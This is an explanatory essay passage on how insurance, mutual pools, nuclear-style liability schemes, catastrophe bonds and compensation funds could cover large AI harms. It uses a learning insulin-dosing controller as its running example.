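If a bad update to the dosing controller injured 500 patients, its maker would owe $500 million, and a $50 million policy would cover only a tenth of that. Nuclear operators, shipowners and the insurers of city office blocks have all faced losses too large for any one of them to bear, and most proposals for AI copy their solutions.

In a pool, many insurers or firms share one another's losses under common rules. Firms can pool by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and insurers can pool by selling one large policy together. Legislatures can also require firms to carry insurance, and governments can promise to cover losses that private insurance cannot.

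| Arrangement | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to insure | Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause | Somebody has to be willing to sell the cover |
| Mutual club of firms | No usable price, because members can pay after the loss | The club can pay only what its members can |
| Pool of insurers | Too little capacity at any one insurer | The insurers still need a price |
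| State guarantee | Losses beyond the means of private firms | Taxpayers carry the risk, perhaps for nothing |

### A duty to insure

Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance because an injured pedestrian can't collect damages from a driver with no money. A company that can do more damage than it can pay for creates the same problem for the people it harms, and it also has less reason to be careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to limit further harm. For example, a maker with $20 million and no insurance loses the same $20 million whether its update injures 20 patients or 500.

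Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further than ordinary motor insurance. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people, including the person in the driving seat. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

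The Act also lets a policy exclude the insured person's own injuries if they result directly from software alterations that the policy prohibits and that she made or knew about, or from her failure to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. The insurer still has to pay other victims, and can then claim the money back from her.

That rule assumes that people make the alterations and that the newest version is the safest, and neither is true of the controller. A policy on these terms would pay the patient, because she did not write update 36. But a patient who had refused every update since January would have been safer, and could have lost her cover if the company had labelled the updates safety-critical.

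The European Parliament twice proposed compulsory insurance for AI. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider requiring insurance for some categories of robots, as for cars, with a fund to compensate victims of uninsured robots. It also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of makers, owners and users who paid into the fund.

A more detailed resolution in October 2020 proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry liability insurance. Operators could have pleaded force majeure, but not that the system had acted autonomously. The resolution would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million, shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If a court had treated update 36 as one operation, 500 injured patients would have received €4,000 each. The cap would have made the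 risk easy to insure, but would have left most of it with the patients.

Neither resolution became law. The liability proposal that the Commission made in 2022 and later withdrew did not require insurance. The Commission promised only to look at the question again.

### How American nuclear plants share a loss

In the 1950s, American power companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this with a duty to insure, a pool of insurers, a sharing arrangement among the plants and a role for the state.

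Each plant site must carry the largest liability policy that insurers will sell, currently $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Its average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants.)

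If a reactor accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor owner in the country helps to pay the excess through retrospective premiums, which members of a pool pay after a loss. The federal rule (eCFR) requires each large power reactor to take part in "an industry retrospective rating plan". An accident costing $2 billion would leave $1.5 billion to divide equally among 95 reactors, including the damaged one, or about $15.8 million each.

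Each reactor's share is capped at about $158 million, so the second layer can raise about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge for claims above that brings the total to more than $16 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the third layer, but the NRC says only that Congress is committed to deciding whether further relief is necessary.

The second layer is still untested. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that no accident had ever exceeded the first. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, against $140 million of cover at the time. The Act also limits what an owner pays in any one year, and in 2018 that limit was $19.0 million per reactor. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims of an accident large enough to need the second layer might have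 to wait for payment.

### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners founded their first club for sharing losses in 1855, although no law required them to. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces these protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs to the Merchant Shipping Act of 1854, which exposed owners to large new claims for injuries and damage that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve P&I clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships.

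A club charges its members at the start of the year. If claims turn out worse than expected, it can charge them again for the same year, which is in effect a retrospective premium. An owner who leaves may have to pay a final sum to cover such charges, so owners can't avoid them by resigning once the losses become known. Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and the clubs share the excess. For 2025–26, their reinsurance extended cover to $3.1 billion for a single claim, and their agreement to share any amount above that takes the limit to about $9 billion.

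The clubs' rules are a better explanation for how they avoid moral hazard than the one Afroze gives, which is that everyone pays for a large loss. Members must meet safety requirements and keep their crews trained, or the club raises their charges or refuses to cover them. Sharing losses weakens the incentive to be careful, since an owner who pays only a small fraction of the cost of his own accidents has less reason to prevent them.

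Victims of a shipowner's carelessness can still go unpaid if the shipowner goes bankrupt, because the clubs traditionally reimburse a member only after the member has paid the claim. In 1990 the House of Lords held that cargo owners could not recover from the clubs when bankrupt shipowners had paid nothing. Parliament removed that obstacle in 2010 for claims over death and personal injury. If an AI mutual copied the old rule, people harmed by a bankrupt member could be left without compensation.

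### When insurers have no price at all

In 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked part of the City of London, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. They could not estimate the probability of another bomb, and a single one could cost hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1993 British insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that now covers about £2 trillion of commercial property.

An insurer that belongs to Pool Re keeps part of each terrorism loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from a fund of several billion pounds built from members' premiums. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed, to be repaid from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee and has not had to use it in more than thirty years. The arrangement suits a risk nobody can price, because the state supplies cash at once and the insurers have years to pay it back.

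Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Congress then created a federal guarantee that charges insurers nothing in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

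### Paying after the loss

Retrospective premiums matter for a learning system because they don't require the forecast that an ordinary insurer can't make. Suppose ten makers each have their own model and a fleet like the dosing controller's, and each maker has a 1% chance a year of a bad update that costs $500 million. They agree to split any such loss equally after it happens, so each pays $50 million.

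Makers that share losses through a pool, paying in after each loss, don't need to know the chance of a loss in advance. If an insurer charges for a 1% chance and the true chance is 2%, it collects half of what it needs, while the pool collects twice as often. The pool also doesn't depend on the probability staying the same from one update to the next, or on last year's claims predicting this year's. The makers only have to agree on who belongs, which losses count and how to divide them.

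With or without the pool, each maker pays an average of $5 million a year. Alone, a maker faces a 1% chance each year of a $500 million bill that would destroy it. In the pool, there is about a 9.6% chance each year of at least one bad update among the ten makers, and each maker's share is then usually $50 million. The chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%.

The members also need to have the money available when a claim is due. An insurer that held $500 million ready would owe its investors $40 million a year at the 8% used earlier, or $4 million per maker. If a bank charged 2% a year for a commitment to lend each maker $50 million, each maker would pay $1 million a year. That is much cheaper, but it would still use up everything the controller's company earns from weekly learning.

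A pool that needs no forecast also gives makers no warning that their updates are losing money. At these odds, bad updates cost each maker five times what it earns from weekly learning, so all ten would do better to freeze their weights. Even a rough insurance premium would have shown them that cost every year. The pool charges them nothing until something goes wrong, and there is about a 37% chance that it charges nothing for ten years. It can make sure that patients are compensated, but somebody still has to estimate the risk to decide whether the updates are worth making.

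### Where the sharing fails

Pooling works only if most members are unharmed when one is hit. If all ten makers used the same base model and a fault in it affected them all, the total loss would be $5 billion and each maker's share would be $500 million, the same as it would have owed alone. If four of the ten shared a model, a fault in it would cost every member $200 million. This is a realistic worry outside medical devices, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments of frontier AI depend on three model providers. Nuclear plants have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Many use similar designs, but a faulty valve does not usually fail in every reactor in the same week.

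Careful members also pay for careless ones. The weekly replay on simulated nights costs a maker $520,000 a year. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of a bad update from 1.2% to 1%, which saves $1 million a year on average. A maker that bore all its own losses would run the replay, but one in the pool would skip it because it gets back only a tenth of the saving, $100,000. If all ten skip it, each saves $520,000 a year but pays $1 million more in contributions.

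Requiring the maker at fault to pay the first part of the loss would make the replay worthwhile in this example only if that part were about $233 million, which would defeat the purpose of the pool. Lasting pools therefore rely more on inspection and the threat of expulsion than on financial incentives. The American nuclear industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings, and the institute brought about their removal by taking those warnings to the company's board and the regulator.

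Bankrupt members pay nothing, so if three of the ten makers could not pay, the other seven would owe about $71 million each, and one or two of those might then fail as well. If the rules did not make the survivors cover the gap, the patients would receive $150 million less than they were owed. The member that caused the loss is the most likely to be unable to pay, since it will be losing customers and facing legal costs. Reactor owners are unusually good debtors because they are large companies with plants that they cannot move, whereas an AI start-up may have little besides rented computers and its staff.

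A pool can ask for security in advance, such as a bank guarantee, but this raises the cost of joining and excludes the weakest firms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses "residual liability", under which the rest of the industry would pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. This would protect victims and give every developer a reason to watch its rivals, but the soundest firms would pay the most.

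### Proposals modelled on nuclear power

Trout's 2024 paper applies the nuclear model to the developers of the most capable AI models. The proposal would make them strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not the businesses that use its models. Liability would also be capped, and Trout suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care.

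These developers would also have to buy insurance, partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. The other reason is a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value. The developer that pushes ahead fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and paying a premium forces it to take account of the insurer's estimate.

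The controller would probably fall outside this scheme, because 500 injuries would be a disaster for one company but not for a country. Exclusive liability would still help with shared base models. If ten device makers built on one model and a fault in it injured their patients, the model's developer would be liable for all the harm and would have to buy cover for the combined loss. The makers would not need to pool a loss that none of them could diversify. However, a maker who integrated the model carelessly would escape liability.

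Deciding which events qualify would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A release of radiation is easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need. A gradual rise in bedtime doses could easily lead to such a dispute.

The 2025 study is by the same author, who by then worked for the AI insurer AIUC, although AIUC did not fund the research. It would apply the duty to a few leading developers and to named catastrophic risks, with cover of about $2 billion or more. It would also bar captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because otherwise the richest developers would pay premiums to themselves and nobody outside would check their work.

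Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6–10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for a reactor site. Trout expects no insurer to sell much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers did not.

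*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) argues for the same kind of mutual, whose members would enforce standards, review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. Dattani also works for AIUC, so the two leading advocates of the idea have the same employer. The proposal's main strength is that members know far more about the models than any insurer does. But a mutual of four or five developers would be very small, which is its main weakness. A $2 billion loss split five ways would cost each member $400 million, and if the cause were a technique that several members use, they could have losses at the same time.

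### Sector pools, bonds and a compensation fund

Afroze would organise compulsory mutuals by sector, beginning with finance, human resources and health care. Makers of AI systems and organisations that use them would have to join if they were above certain sizes. An employer would have to join if it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover the money from any member that had broken its rules.

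Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million, all the pools would share losses from there to $500 million, and reinsurance would cover the rest. If the three pools shared equally, an update to the dosing controller that caused $500 million in losses would cost the health-care pool $200 million and the other two $150 million each. Banks and recruiters would be paying for insulin overdoses they could not have prevented. They might accept this because the health-care pool would also help pay for their mistakes, but all three sectors could be relying on the same few base models, in which case one fault could cause losses in all of them at once.

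Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors' money instead. Investors buy the bond, their money goes into a separate account, and the company pays them interest. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money, which pays for the damage. Because the cash is already in the account, nobody has to trust the investors to pay later. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that leading developers would pay 10–14% of the cover amount a year, assuming that 2% of the money is lost in an average year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Under the same formula with a 1% chance of loss, $500 million of cover for the dosing controller would cost $25 million to $35 million a year.

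The bond also needs a trigger that determines when investors lose their money. A court's award is accurate but slow, so the trigger could instead be a measured event, which is quicker but may miss the harm. For example, if the controller's bond paid out whenever the fleet recorded more than 500 dangerous lows in a week, update 36 would not have triggered it, because that update produced about 413. Investors may also hesitate because an AI disaster big enough to trigger the bond would probably lower AI companies' share prices too, so those who hold the shares could lose on both at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, bonds remain a small part of other markets, at about 0.5% of cyber cover, and somebody still has to assess the risk before investors will buy.

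The simplest scheme is a compensation fund financed by a fixed levy, like the American oil spill fund, which collects a tax on each barrel. A levy of $500 a year on each of 100,000 learning devices would raise $50 million a year, so saving enough for one bad update would take ten years. The fund could borrow from the state in the meantime. Trout regards such funds as the worst arrangement for safety, because everyone pays the same amount however careful they are, and would use them only alongside strict regulation. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution opposed filling gaps in insurance with a publicly financed EU scheme. Where the development-risk defence applies, however, a fund may be the only source of money for victims of a fault that nobody could have discovered.

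### Charging for the near miss

Some disasters would be too large for any pool or insurer to cover. Weil proposes that courts charge developers earlier, by adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation when a smaller harm could easily have been far worse. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make AI companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

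Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells a system with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected liability is $20,000 a year. Suppose also that the weakness that could cause this damage has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident. Adding $98 million in punitive damages to each minor accident would raise the expected liability by $980,000, to $1 million a year.

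A jury would have to estimate the one-in-100,000 chance, and the answer would change tenfold if the chance were one in 10,000. Weil acknowledged, in work published by the Institute for Law & AI, that the method struggles when a disaster is unlikely to give any warning. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil's proposal would need a change in the law.

Compulsory insurance is also in tension with the other proposals. Weil wants developers to carry insurance and face punitive damages, yet liability is easier to insure when punitive damages are limited. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a framework that combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and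 colleagues, 2024) recommends all three for parts of the AI industry. In states such as Florida that bar insurance for punitive damages, a victim may recover ordinary compensation from the insurer, but the company may have no money left to pay the punitive damages. This matters less if punitive damages are meant to deter companies that still have something to lose.

### What legislators proposed in 2026

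In 2026, American politicians argued mainly about who should be liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that the Trump administration preferred existing liability law to new safety rules, although there are few precedents to settle whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does damage.

Three drafts in Congress took different approaches. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan then drafted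 the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026).

Making it easier to sue helps the patient only if the defendant can pay. The audits and incident reports in Trahan's earlier draft might do more for insurance than the right to sue, because they would give insurers and pools some of the information they now lack.

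### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to act as private regulators, inspecting customers and charging careless ones more. Opponents expect moral hazard to outweigh any such effect, since insured customers have less reason to be careful. Trout's 2025 study reviews cases on both sides and examines when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard.

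The good examples of insurers monitoring and pricing risk are mostly specialised insurers with large sums at risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds, and its ratings agree reasonably well with the regulator's reports. Studies of underground fuel tanks found that risk-based insurance pricing reduced leaks. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became about 30% safer, although they were safer than average to begin with.

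Other insurers have increased risk or failed to reduce it. One study found strong evidence that buying car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurers of company directors often fail to restrain misconduct. Employers' insurers have tended to teach firms how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than discrimination itself, and some cyber insurers have brought in lawyers who hide damaging findings.

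Trout's explanation for those last cases is that a liability insurer can reduce what it pays either by preventing injuries or by making them harder to prove. The second option is a serious concern for systems that change their weights. The controller's insurer might find it cheaper to advise the company not to compare the September doses with January's than to pay for a replay. Strict liability weakens this incentive because the insurer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. A rule that counts missing records against the company would weaken it further.

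Insurance also does more for safety when policies are few and large, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake will study its customer closely. It helps if one insurer dominates, since competitors can otherwise copy its safety work or undercut it. Mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders, because the customers who pay for prevention also keep the savings. The controller's insurer would meet some of these conditions, especially if the device makers formed a mutual club.

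Insurers struggle with risks that change quickly, because they cannot tell which precautions will still matter next year. They also struggle with injuries that take years to appear, because they cannot adjust the premium in time. The controller raises both problems, since it updates weekly and can cause slow harm such as eye damage.

Trout's argument is plausible, but it rests on examples from cars, fuel tanks and nuclear plants, and Trout calls for more empirical testing. Without pricing each update accurately, an insurer could at least impose simple conditions, as cyber insurers do when they refuse to cover companies that lack two-factor login. For the controller, those conditions might be a dose cap, a log that somebody reads and a stored copy of every version.

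### The case against compulsion

A law requiring insurance that nobody sells would in effect ban the product. If a law required $500 million of insurance for the controller and insurers were willing to sell it, the maker would pay $30 million to $50 million a year at the rates insurers quoted Trout, or $3,000 to $5,000 per patient. A lower requirement would be easier to meet, but Trout expects a broad duty with limits of about $100 million to produce policies full of exclusions and little attention from insurers. The lower limit would also leave most of the 500 patients uncompensated.

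Compulsory insurance and pooling can also protect established companies from new competitors. Equal contributions of $50 million would ruin a small maker, so a pool would have to charge by size. A firm with 500 of the pool's 100,000 patients would owe $2.5 million of a $500 million loss. Inspection costs are harder to match to a firm's size, because testing a controller costs about the same for 500 patients as for 50,000. Trout (2024) responds to the concern about competition by arguing that advanced AI will tend towards monopoly anyway. That may be true of the largest models, but it is a poor reason to accept fewer makers of insulin devices.

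A compulsory insurer might lobby courts and legislatures to keep its customers' liability low. Governments might also leave to private inspectors work that governments should learn to do themselves. Trout thinks both dangers are manageable, citing a study that found little sign that insurers influenced the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. The second danger is harder to dismiss, because a government that relies on the industry's mutual insurer to understand the industry's models will have few people who can tell when the insurer is wrong.

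For the dosing controller, a legislature could avoid the worst of these problems by requiring insurance only while the weights keep changing. A maker that could not find or afford cover would have to freeze the device's weights, but patients would still have a working device. A general-purpose assistant could also stay on the market with frozen weights, which most assistants already have. The requirement would most affect products that are not useful with frozen weights, such as a system that has to learn each new attack on a bank as it happens.
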